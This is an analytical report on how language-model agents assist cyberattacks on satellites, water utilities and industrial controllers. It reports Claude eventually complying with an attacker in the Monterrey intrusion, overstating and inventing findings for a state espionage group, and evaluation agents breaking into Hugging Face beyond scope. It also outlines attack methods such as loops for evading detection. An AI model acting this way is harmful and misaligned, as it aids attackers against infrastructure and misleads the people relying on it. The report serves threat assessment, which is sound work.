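An older case shows how much an attack can depend on access to equipment. In 1986 John MacDougall, an engineer at a Florida company that transmitted television to satellites, replaced a film on HBO with a message complaining about the channel's prices. Kaspersky ICS CERT notes that he knew the satellite's position and frequencies from public manuals and enthusiasts' magazines. Thousands of people could have read the same material, but he also had access to a transmitting antenna through his job.

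Counts of attacks on space systems vary enormously with the definition of an attack. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, open sources record slightly more than a hundred between 1957 and the early 2020s. Broader definitions give thousands or tens of thousands a year. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, found 407 operations in 2025 by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. Hackers on such channels have reason to exaggerate, and many of the operations may have been minor. None of these totals measures how often attackers have taken control of a spacecraft.

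### What a model could have read

A lot of spacecraft software is public. NASA publishes the source code of its core Flight System (cFS), which government, commercial and academic missions use to run their spacecraft. The standards for formatting and protecting messages to spacecraft are also public, as are some of the programs that mission-control centres use. Language models have probably trained on much of this material, though outsiders can't check this.

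Other information is harder to get. *SpyChain* (2025), a study of attacks through satellite suppliers, explains that suppliers typically deliver compiled programs and a description of how to connect to them, but not the source code. Even the company assembling the satellite can't easily see what these programs do. The table shows what this means for an attacker using a model.

| Knowledge | Who has it | How a model could get it |
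| --- | --- | --- |
| Communication standards | Anyone | Training text, or a download |
| Open-source flight and control software | Anyone | Training text, or a copy to run and study |
| Suppliers' components | The supplier, with compiled copies at the customer | Analysis of a stolen copy |
| A mission's own commands and design | The operator and its contractors | Documents and software on their networks |
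| Encryption keys | The operator | Theft only |

The argument that training data limits models is strongest for a satellite mission's own commands and design, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. A wrong guess about a command will probably achieve nothing. But the software that operators use to send commands has to contain them, so an intruder on the right computer may be able to read them. Documents can also leak. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Telegram channel claimed Iranian hackers had taken data about satellite designs from four Emirati companies. The channel presents itself as an Iranian news agency, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

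A well-made cryptographic key is a random number, so even a system with perfect deductive skill could not work it out from other facts. An attacker has to steal the key, find a flaw that makes it unnecessary, or choose a satellite that doesn't need one. The last option is realistic, because ENISA lists missing cryptography among the main weaknesses of commercial satellites. Many of these satellites also stay in service for decades on old hardware.

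Models may already make the public material easier to use. In Pultarova's *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, an undated Space.com article, Andrzej Olchawa, a security engineer at VisionSpace, says that understanding a spacecraft's commands and telemetry once meant studying thousands of technical pages. He thinks a person with little expertise can now have a model write software to interpret them. Olchawa knows the field well; he and Starcik demonstrated attacks on two open-source mission-control programs and on cFS in *Burning Trashing Spacecraft Crashing* (2025). But he does not cite a trial with beginners, which would be stronger evidence of what they can do than an expert's opinion.

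Damaging a spacecraft can take less knowledge than controlling it. In 1988 a Soviet operator left a hyphen out of a command to Phobos 1, a probe on its way to Mars. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, the altered command started an unused test sequence that shut down the thrusters that kept the probe pointed correctly. Its solar panels no longer faced the sun, the battery ran down and the probe was lost. A model that garbled a command could in principle damage a spacecraft in the same way, just as Claude disabled a controller by mistake in Forescout's experiment. However, the Soviet command came from the real control centre, on a day when the computer that should have checked it was out of order. An outsider would first need a way to send a command that the spacecraft would accept.

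### The flaw in CryptoLib

The clearest result on space software is the discovery of a flaw in CryptoLib, the open-source software that protects communications between NASA spacecraft and the ground. AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* reports that the security company's automated analyser found the flaw in 2025. A developer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had added the faulty code three years earlier, and it had remained through reviews, tests and a major reorganisation of the software.

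The program acted on text from its settings without checking it properly, which is a familiar kind of mistake. The text passed through several files before it could do any harm. AISLE thinks other tools missed the flaw because most of them examine one function at a time, whereas its analyser followed the data all the way through. An AISLE researcher chose CryptoLib because it is important to space missions, and the analyser then ran without manual intervention.

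This account comes from the company that sells the analyser, but the flaw was real. Donovan Ice, who maintains CryptoLib, proposed a fix on the day of the report, and a corrected version came out three days later.

Exploiting the CryptoLib flaw required local access to the system running the software, permission to change its login settings, and some action by a user. An attacker would therefore already have had to get into the operator's systems another way, such as with a stolen account. The flaw could then have exposed keys and data or disrupted communications with a spacecraft. This danger was more limited than news coverage suggested. Space.com's *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* says that an attacker could have hijacked a spacecraft remotely. AISLE says nobody has detected an attack that used the flaw.

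The company reported the flaw four days before the public announcement, and Ice wrote the repair. The same article's headline wrongly says that AI found and fixed the flaw in four days. The company has not said how long the search took.

The CryptoLib find is more evidence that automated systems can find zero-days, this time in software made for space. But the analyser had the complete source code, as in most of the earlier searches, so the find does not show how well such a system would do with a supplier's compiled component or a mission's private software. AISLE also describes a combination of analysis techniques without saying how much of the work a language model did.

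### Planning a mission

Two benchmarks test whether models can reason about what satellites do. The first, *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), appeared in January 2026 as AstroReason-Bench. It gives agents the work of a mission planner, such as scheduling observations, designing a group of satellites or arranging for one satellite to relay another's data. A separate program then checks whether the agent's plan is physically possible, whether it stays within the available resources and how much it achieves.

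The October 2026 version compares five agent systems on 35 held-out cases from seven task families. On several families, the strongest agents came close to or beat the scores of specialised planning software. Weaker agents often failed to produce a valid plan that achieved much, and even the strongest did worse on tasks that depended heavily on geometry or design.

Agents that failed had either misunderstood what the task required or searched poorly for a solution. Successful agents wrote their own planning programs and used the checker's feedback to correct them. Giving agents a written procedure or notes from earlier attempts helped only when it supplied something they lacked. This fits the results on industrial controllers, where better information about the process improved the agents' success rate.

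These are impressive results for planning, but they don't measure skill at attack. The agent starts with the information and authority of a legitimate planner. It does not have to break into anything, work out secret commands or deal with an operator who is trying to regain control. It can also use the checker to find out what is wrong with a plan before the plan can do damage. An intruder would have no such checker unless they built or stole one.

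### Working out what a satellite is doing

The second benchmark, from May 2026, takes the position of an analyst who watches somebody else's satellite. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AstroMind*, built 133 scenarios from simulated orbits and real observations, with measurement errors and invented intelligence reports, some of them contradictory. They analysed 399 questions of three kinds:

- 66 questions about intent, such as whether a satellite is holding its position or approaching another one
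- 241 questions about the details of a manoeuvre, such as how much the satellite changed its speed
- 92 questions about the threat that a manoeuvre poses

This is abduction (guessing a cause that would explain an observation) applied to space, because the same movement may have several explanations. The guess must also obey the laws of physics.

No model was best at everything. Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) was the most accurate on intent. QwQ, which is the same size, was best at judging threats and had the lowest typical error on manoeuvres when it gave a usable number. GPT-OSS (20 billion parameters) gave the best explanations by the benchmark's scoring. It also gave usable numbers most often, but for only 136 of the 241 manoeuvre questions (56%). Some of the other answers may have been in the wrong form rather than wrong about the physics.

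Liu and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a model's training data and its reasoning style matter as much as its size. This gives the sceptics some support, since it suggests that models are not equally good at every subject. However, the models they compared differed in many ways at once, so they could not isolate the effect of the training data. They also found that a structured reasoning prompt helped every 8-billion-parameter model they tested, especially those that could already keep track of the physics.

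The tests covered only open-weight models, all far below the level of GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading models can do. The benchmark also involves no hacking. A model could identify every manoeuvre correctly and still be unable to break into a ground station, or be excellent at hacking and know nothing about orbits.

Both kinds of skill would matter to an intruder who had already gained control of a satellite and wanted to steer it somewhere. The benchmarks cover part of the steering. A model's weakness at orbital calculations would not protect a satellite from an attacker who had a person to do them with ordinary software.

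### The warning from Estonia

Researchers at CR14, an Estonian centre for cybersecurity research and training, told Pultarova that an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit in as little as two years. Kristjan Keskküla, who runs the centre's simulated space network, worries about agents that can plan, act and find new ways into systems. He thinks attackers could make one satellite collide with another. The fragments could endanger other spacecraft for years.

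He gives good reasons for concern. Many older satellites that still work have no protection against hacking, and operators have launched about 8,000 satellites in roughly three years. CR14 also has relevant experience from running exercises in which people attack and defend virtual copies of space systems. But the researchers gave no probability, and they wrote "as little as" two years, which is their earliest date rather than their best guess. They also cited no test in which an agent carried out such an attack.

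A deliberate collision is also among the hardest outcomes to achieve. The attacker would need a satellite that can change its orbit, commands it will accept and very accurate predictions of where both objects will be. The operators of either satellite might notice in time and move it out of the way. Disrupting a satellite's service is much easier, as the Viasat attack showed. The forecast may therefore be too early about collisions even if it is right about attacks on ground systems.

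Clémence Poirier, a security researcher at ETH Zurich who also counted the 407 operations, told Pultarova that no AI-enabled attack on a space system was known. But attackers had used models to prepare. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, had used language models to research satellite communications and radar.

Her statement is good evidence that no such attack had become public, but weaker evidence that none had happened. If a model helps someone write a deceptive email or understand a manual, the victim may never learn that a model was used. An agent that ran a whole attack by itself would be more likely to leave signs, such as an unusual pace or many repeated attempts, but investigators would still have to recognise them.

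### No published test against a spacecraft

No published test seems to have had an agent based on a language model attack a simulated spacecraft. The nearest experiments use models to help people attack simulated ground systems. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of how agents might carry out cyberattacks, suggests that they could interfere with unencrypted satellite communications. But the two satellite systems it cites are defensive, one for finding anomalies in telemetry and one for detecting attacks on a satellite network's routing.

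Defenders have also begun to use AI on real networks. According to the Associated Press' *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026), an AI-assisted product called Argo now helps demonstrate the resilience of Viasat's network. Checking a network with the operator's cooperation does not measure how far an agent could get without that cooperation.

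On the ground, a satellite operator's office network resembles other office networks, so the Astra models' success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, is relevant to it. Mission control is more specialised, and no published result shows whether a model that broke into the office network could recognise the right system in mission control, learn the mission's commands and use them correctly.

Human hackers have gone further, though under favourable conditions. In 2023, a team from the aerospace company Thales Alenia Space gained access to normally restricted parts of the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite under the agency's supervision, according to SatNews' *ESA oversees on-orbit cybersecurity demo* (2023). The agency used OPS-SAT to test software that was too risky for other satellites, so the result may not apply to a satellite that runs only its operator's programs.

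The same year, teams in the US competition Hack-A-Sat 4 attacked Moonlighter, a satellite launched for security tests. One challenge was to point the satellite at a target and take a picture, which no team managed, according to Payload's *Moonlighter's second act to test cyber tech in orbit*. The teams may have failed more because of the contest's conditions than because satellites are hard to control, but their result would be a useful comparison for an agent given the same task.

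Researchers could run such a test on NOS3, a virtual spacecraft released by NASA that combines flight software and a ground station with simulated hardware such as radios, thrusters and cameras. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) used it to check whether weaknesses in the design of cFS remain exploitable in a complete system, and *SpyChain* used it to study malicious components. Engineers have also connected language-model agents to NOS3 for ordinary spacecraft operations, so the technical components for an attack test already exist.

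A successful attack would be hard to interpret. NOS3 is public, so a model may have read its code and documentation in training, and its success could reflect memory of the simulator. Researchers could reduce this risk by giving the virtual spacecraft a new set of commands and replacing some of its open components with compiled ones. Running the same agent with and without the mission's documents would then show how much it can work out from telemetry alone. The test should also limit when the agent can contact the spacecraft. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station for only minutes at a time, so an agent that had to wait for the next pass to test each guess would learn much more slowly than one attached to a controller in a laboratory.

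## Real attacks in which models took part

People have used models against a water utility, industrial controllers, and many companies and government bodies, though Poirier knew of no AI-enabled attack on a space system. These attacks targeted live systems, which laboratory tests can only imitate. But investigators see only the traces an attacker leaves, and most of them work for companies that sell models or security.

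### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government organisations and steal large amounts of data. The start-up Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from the campaign in late February. One of the victims was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area, so Gambit asked the industrial security firm Dragos for help. Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that it examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that a model had written.

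The size of the whole campaign is uncertain. Help Net Security, citing Gambit, counts nine government bodies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 in addition to the utility. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach. These disagreements matter little for the utility, because Dragos could study the attack tools directly.

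Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and did most of the technical work. It first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish.

OpenAI and Gambit describe those reports differently. OpenAI said the attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Gambit's Curtis Simpson said the reports told the attacker which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Both accounts can be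 true, because a summary of stolen data can end with a recommendation. OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. Within hours, without being asked to look for control systems, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control equipment and the office network. Claude identified what the server was for and recommended it as a priority target because of its link to critical infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

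It also identified that only one password protected the gateway. It read the supplier's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems or learned anything about how they worked.

| Stage | What the person decided | What Claude worked out |
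| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring the office network | To gather information and look for data | Which server led towards the control systems, and why it mattered |
| Choosing a way in | To go after the gateway | That the password was the most promising weak point |
| Trying to cross into OT | Nothing that Dragos reports | Which passwords to try, partly from the supplier's documents |
| After the failure | To return to stealing data | Nothing that Dragos reports |

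Dragos stresses how much Claude did on its own, but Help Net Security writes that the attacker instructed Claude to attack the gateway. If so, a person still decided to go from stealing data to trying to attack infrastructure.

Claude needed only modest reasoning to recognise the gateway. Dragos says Claude had no prior context about industrial systems, but this describes the attacker's prompts, not Claude's training data. The gateway is a commercial product with public documentation, so Claude may have recalled it from its training data. But Claude also had to apply this knowledge to a network it hadn't seen before, and it picked out the server that mattered most to an attacker interested in the water supply.

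The failed crossing is weak evidence about Claude's limits too, because Claude failed to guess the password, and better reasoning about water treatment would not have helped it do so.

Dragos found no new capability against industrial equipment. The attacker's main tool was a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote and kept improving during the intrusion. All 49 of its modules built on publicly available techniques. A second tool went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that Claude reduced days or weeks of such work to hours, based on how long the work usually takes rather than on a timed comparison.

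Without a model, the attacker would probably still have stolen data, perhaps more slowly, but might never have noticed the gateway. Dragos concludes that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that the model supplied it. It points out that far more intruders understand office networks than understand plants, and worries that models will steer those who know office networks towards industrial targets.

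Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a reason to stress this danger. But it also says its investigations have not found attackers using autonomous agents to disrupt infrastructure, and that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the threat. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, similarly describes AI-enabled attacks in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but as already making common weaknesses easier to exploit.

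### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

In Monterrey the attacker never reached a controller. In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that other attackers were using AI-generated scripts to reach Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). According to their report, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers search the internet for PLCs that are exposed or poorly protected. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a PLC's memory and control program. The most frequent targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

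The agencies think the attackers are probably scouting and practising. They report that the attackers have read data from controllers and written data to them, possibly to test their tools or to prepare for later disruption. In the main text, the agencies don't identify any attacker or damaged plant, or say how many victims there were.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes attacks "at an unprecedented scale" and AI systems that can combine exploits to take control of PLCs. The agencies make neither claim in the main text.

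The attackers rely on known flaws, default passwords and a freely available software library that communicates with Siemens controllers. Siemens said the advisory contains no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie. Sceptics accept that models can combine public material like this, and doing so seems to be enough to read from and write to a badly protected controller. It may not be enough to cause lasting harm, since almost half of the PLCBench runs that changed a relevant value could not keep the process in the harmful state.

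The targeted device models include safety controllers, which are meant to stop a process from becoming dangerous. An attacker who altered one could remove that protection, making a harmful change easier to sustain. The agencies don't report that anyone has done so.

The agencies claim that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write working tools of this kind. If true, this would settle the disagreement about unskilled attackers, but the agencies give no example of an unskilled attacker and no comparison with attackers who worked without a model. They also don't explain how they know that a model wrote the scripts, though they may have evidence that they can't publish.

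Their claim seems to conflict with Wylie's trial at S4x26, in which AI coding tools struggled with specialised industrial protocols. The free library may explain the difference, because it composes the protocol messages, so the model only has to do ordinary programming. Keppler and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models special tools for substation equipment.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

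Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was the first detailed account of a model doing most of the work in a real attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the report, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

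The group had built a scaffold that divided each attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. The copies explored networks, looked for flaws, wrote attacks, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. They worked mostly with open-source tools that professional security testers also use.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an attack and exploring the systems behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

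A person who does a small share of the work can still provide most of the judgement. Someone who reviews a plan for ten minutes can notice that it makes no sense and stop it, a check that an agent acting alone would lack.

Claude often overstated its findings to GTG-1002 and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The group therefore had to check Claude's results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An invented password fails as soon as it is tried, but an agent acting alone might not notice that a discovery was worthless.

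Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. They could not check, because the evidence is in Anthropic's records. The company inferred the model's share of the work from the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at times came several a second. No person could type that fast, but an ordinary script could send requests at that rate, so the speed alone does not show that Claude was deciding what to do next.

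The campaign is good evidence that a model can do much of the work of breaking into well-resourced organisations. It is weaker evidence about attacks on industrial plants. Chemical manufacturers were among the targets, but the group wanted information, and Anthropic describes no attempt to reach industrial equipment.

### What people still decide

Other attackers soon began working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved suspected state spies, criminals and political activists. In some cases, groups of AI agents attacked several victims for hours or days with little supervision. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, such as Mythos.

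People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to profit from them, but they often left the rest to the model. Some criminals gave it a general goal, such as collecting data with a stolen password, without understanding the victim's network. This is the clearest evidence from real attacks that a model can make up for knowledge the attacker lacks, at least in office networks and cloud services.

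None of the operations depended on a wholly new technique, but some involved new flaws. A lone activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Chinese-speaking operators used agents to search network equipment software, and the agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Like the flaws found in Anthropic's own searches, these seem to be new instances of familiar kinds of mistake.

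Agents searched for flaws by repeatedly guessing where one might be, writing an attack and testing it on their operators' copy of the product. A Russian espionage group used a similar loop for its malware. When a security product detected the malware, agents changed and retested it until the product no longer detected it. Both loops showed clearly whether each attempt had worked, and failed attempts carried almost no risk because no victim could see them. An agent working on a live plant would have neither advantage unless the people running the agent could buy or build a copy of the equipment.

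Anthropic also found that more autonomy did not mean more harm. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. The sceptical argument applies fully only to a model acting alone, so even if correct, it would not rule out attacks directed by a person.

In the case that came closest to physical infrastructure, criminals broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control how much current electric-car chargers drew in customers' homes. Switching many chargers at once could in principle disturb a local grid. But the group made its money by extortion, so it had reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic does not report that anyone tested the claim.

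Agents have also reached live systems that nobody meant them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How attacks become public

Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they cannot be used to calculate how often such attacks succeed. It reports that GTG-1002 got into a handful of the roughly 30 organisations it targeted, and that the activist who exploited WordPress got into at least 14 of 42. The activist's rate may be higher because political parties and small media outlets were easier to break into than the organisations GTG-1002 chose. The counts do not include how many separate attempts the model made on each target or how often it refused to help.

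Attacks that nobody detected are missing from the known cases. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and no developer can watch an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. The details of the Monterrey case became known because Gambit recovered the attacker's files. Known cases may therefore overrepresent attackers who were careless or relied on commercial models. They may also be biased in the other direction, towards successful break-ins, because victims are more likely to investigate those than failed ones.

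A model's part in a known attack can be uncertain. Help Net Security mentions two groups, GOFFEE and Nimbus Manticore. GOFFEE's malware had characteristics typical of code from a language model, and the security firm Check Point thinks Nimbus Manticore probably used AI to develop its software. These judgements are less reliable than the records from Monterrey. Models may also have taken part in some attacks that nobody has linked to AI.

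The hardest part of judging these attacks is knowing what would have happened without the model. Anthropic tries to assess how much AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth, but there is no matching attacker who worked without AI to compare with. Claims Journal reports that, according to Amazon's researchers, a small group used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. Criminals were scanning the internet for vulnerable devices before they had such tools, so we can't tell how much of that total to attribute to AI without knowing how many firewalls the same group would otherwise have broken into.

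A rise in attacks on industrial computers would be indirect evidence that models were making such attacks easier. Kaspersky's *Q2 2026 saw a rise in ransomware targeting Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company blocked malicious software on the lowest share of these computers since 2022. But the share targeted by ransomware rose in almost every region. These figures mostly reflect common malware, and a few carefully planned attacks on plants would hardly affect them.

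### Is engineering knowledge the scarce ingredient?

The attacks reported so far to have physically disrupted infrastructure had no known AI involvement. TechRadar reported that attackers hit the control equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota in July 2026, with signs of Iranian involvement. An incident involving rail systems in Taiwan delayed four trains by 48 minutes, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026). The attack on Viasat's customers caused far wider disruption, and the attackers didn't need to understand how a satellite works to carry it out.

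Help Net Security draws a stronger conclusion from Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026. It argues that attackers can easily send a command to a controller but lack the engineering knowledge to choose one that does serious damage. The publication, not Kaspersky, calls this knowledge the "scarce ingredient", although Kaspersky's researchers also described many recent attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The table compares five cases from the article.

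| Case | Access to the machinery | Knowledge the attackers seem to have had | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israeli food producer | Yes | How the refrigeration system could fail | Compressors destroyed |
| ZionSiphon | None known | Which changes to a water plant would be harmful | Malware deleted itself |
| Iran-linked attacks on US controllers | Yes, to exposed devices | How to use the suppliers' own software | Project files copied, false data on operators' screens |
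| fast16 | To engineers' computers only | Nuclear weapon design | Corrupted simulation results |
| Monterrey | No | Almost none, apart from what Claude supplied | No effect on the water system |

The food producer and fast16 fit the argument best. The intruder at the food producer picked the few controls that would send liquid into the compressors, and is unlikely to have done so by chance. The malware fast16 dates from 2005, five years before the discovery of Stuxnet. It spread through office networks but falsified the results of engineering simulations only when the calculations matched those used to design nuclear weapons, and few people could have known which calculations to look for.

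ZionSiphon fits less well. Its developers knew they wanted to change chlorine levels, flow and pressure, though they may have lacked the process knowledge to finish the sabotage function. But the obvious gaps, including incomplete support for industrial protocols, were in programming, which models now do well. A similar group with a good coding model might not leave those gaps.

The Iran-linked attackers had access, and they used it to copy files and deceive operators instead of breaking machines. They may not have known how to break them, or they may not have wanted to. Spies may want to stay hidden, a government may save its most destructive options for a war, and criminals usually want money. The rarity of destroyed machinery is therefore not enough to show how scarce the knowledge is.

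Investigators also infer what attackers knew partly from the outcome, which can mislead them. If an intruder changes settings at random and a machine breaks, the damage may look like an expert's work. In Forescout's laboratory, Claude permanently disabled a controller by mistake, and someone who saw only the result might have thought it was deliberate.

Kaspersky's experts don't all describe the work as difficult. Evgeny Goncharov, who heads its industrial security team, said attackers are realising that targeting a factory's OT "is not rocket science", according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector*. He was talking about costly factory shutdowns, which attackers can cause without knowing how to destroy a particular machine. A lack of engineering knowledge seems to limit attackers much more when they want to damage equipment than when they only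 want to interrupt production.

Help Net Security argues that in Monterrey Claude supplied exactly the knowledge that had been missing, because it recognised the gateway and explained its importance. But this showed only that Claude knew about industrial computing. Destroying a compressor would take knowledge of refrigeration, and the attack failed for lack of access before that knowledge could matter. The best evidence on whether models understand physical processes comes from PLCBench, where GPT-5.5 rarely failed to control a simulated process once it could change the right values, though the processes were simple.

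Kaspersky's researchers think that industrial firms are asking public models about their OT problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the expertise the models accumulate. This could happen only if developers train on those conversations and the models retain useful details. An intruder can learn more directly from the victim's own files. According to SOCRadar, the data stolen from the Monterrey utility included about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids. Such records can show what equipment a utility has bought and from whom, and an attacker who has a copy can give them to a model immediately.

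## What separates current models from a system with general deductive skill

If attackers lack engineering knowledge, it matters how quickly a model could acquire it at a plant it had never seen. A system with general deductive skill would need little help, because it could reach correct conclusions in any domain. High test scores alone do not identify such a system, since a model can also get them through long practice at one kind of task.

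### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and treats skill as merely the product of intelligence. A chess program may beat every human, but if its developers programmed its strategy or let it practise on millions of games, its victories are weak evidence of how it would cope with a game it had never played.

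In simplified form, each task contributes to a system's intelligence as follows:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The overall measure is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. Priors are the useful information the system has about the task before it starts learning, and experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't carry over from its starting knowledge and practice. It is zero if whatever worked during practice also works in the test.

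Suppose two systems learn to run the same machine equally well. Both start with priors of 0.2, but the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 1.8. The score is divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.5 for the first system and 2 for the second. If everything else is equal, the first scores four times as high, although someone who saw only the finished performances couldn't tell them apart.

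Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. No general method can calculate that length, so the formula clarifies the idea but does not give a number for a real model. Everything a language model learned in training counts as priors, so it gets less credit for finding a software flaw if its training data included thousands of reports about similar ones.

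Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everyday ideas of intelligence reduce to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

He also treats generality as a matter of degree. People navigate easily in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four, so a system with deductive skill in every domain would be more general than a person. Real systems can only approach that ideal to varying degrees.

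### Signs to look for

An observer could recognise a system close to the ideal by four signs:

- It needs little experience in a new domain, perhaps a few minutes with an unfamiliar machine instead of thousands of simulated hours.
- It keeps what it has learned when the task is over and uses it in the next one.
- It performs about equally well in different domains, including those that few people have written about.
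- It notices when it lacks a fact and goes to find it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most direct public test of the first sign comes from the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which Chollet co-founded. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned.

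The designers left words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games and avoided resemblances to existing ones. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Nothing happens between moves, so speed doesn't matter.

The score for a completed level is

(human's actions / agent's actions)²

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Beating the human earns only a small bonus, and later levels count for more. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports a critic's complaint that ARC Prize designed the scoring to produce low results. Squaring does punish inefficiency, but it can't explain the scores at launch. A model that finished every level in twice the human number of actions would have scored 25%, and the best model scored 0.50%.

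Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

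Models improved very quickly. The table shows scores on private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. All but the last score come from essentially the same minimal set-up.

| Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
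| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. GPT-6 Astra went further. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

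In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra was forming and testing a theory of an unfamiliar system, which sceptics argue models can't do.

### One model, two scores

A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. Neither harness gives the model advice about the games.

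ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

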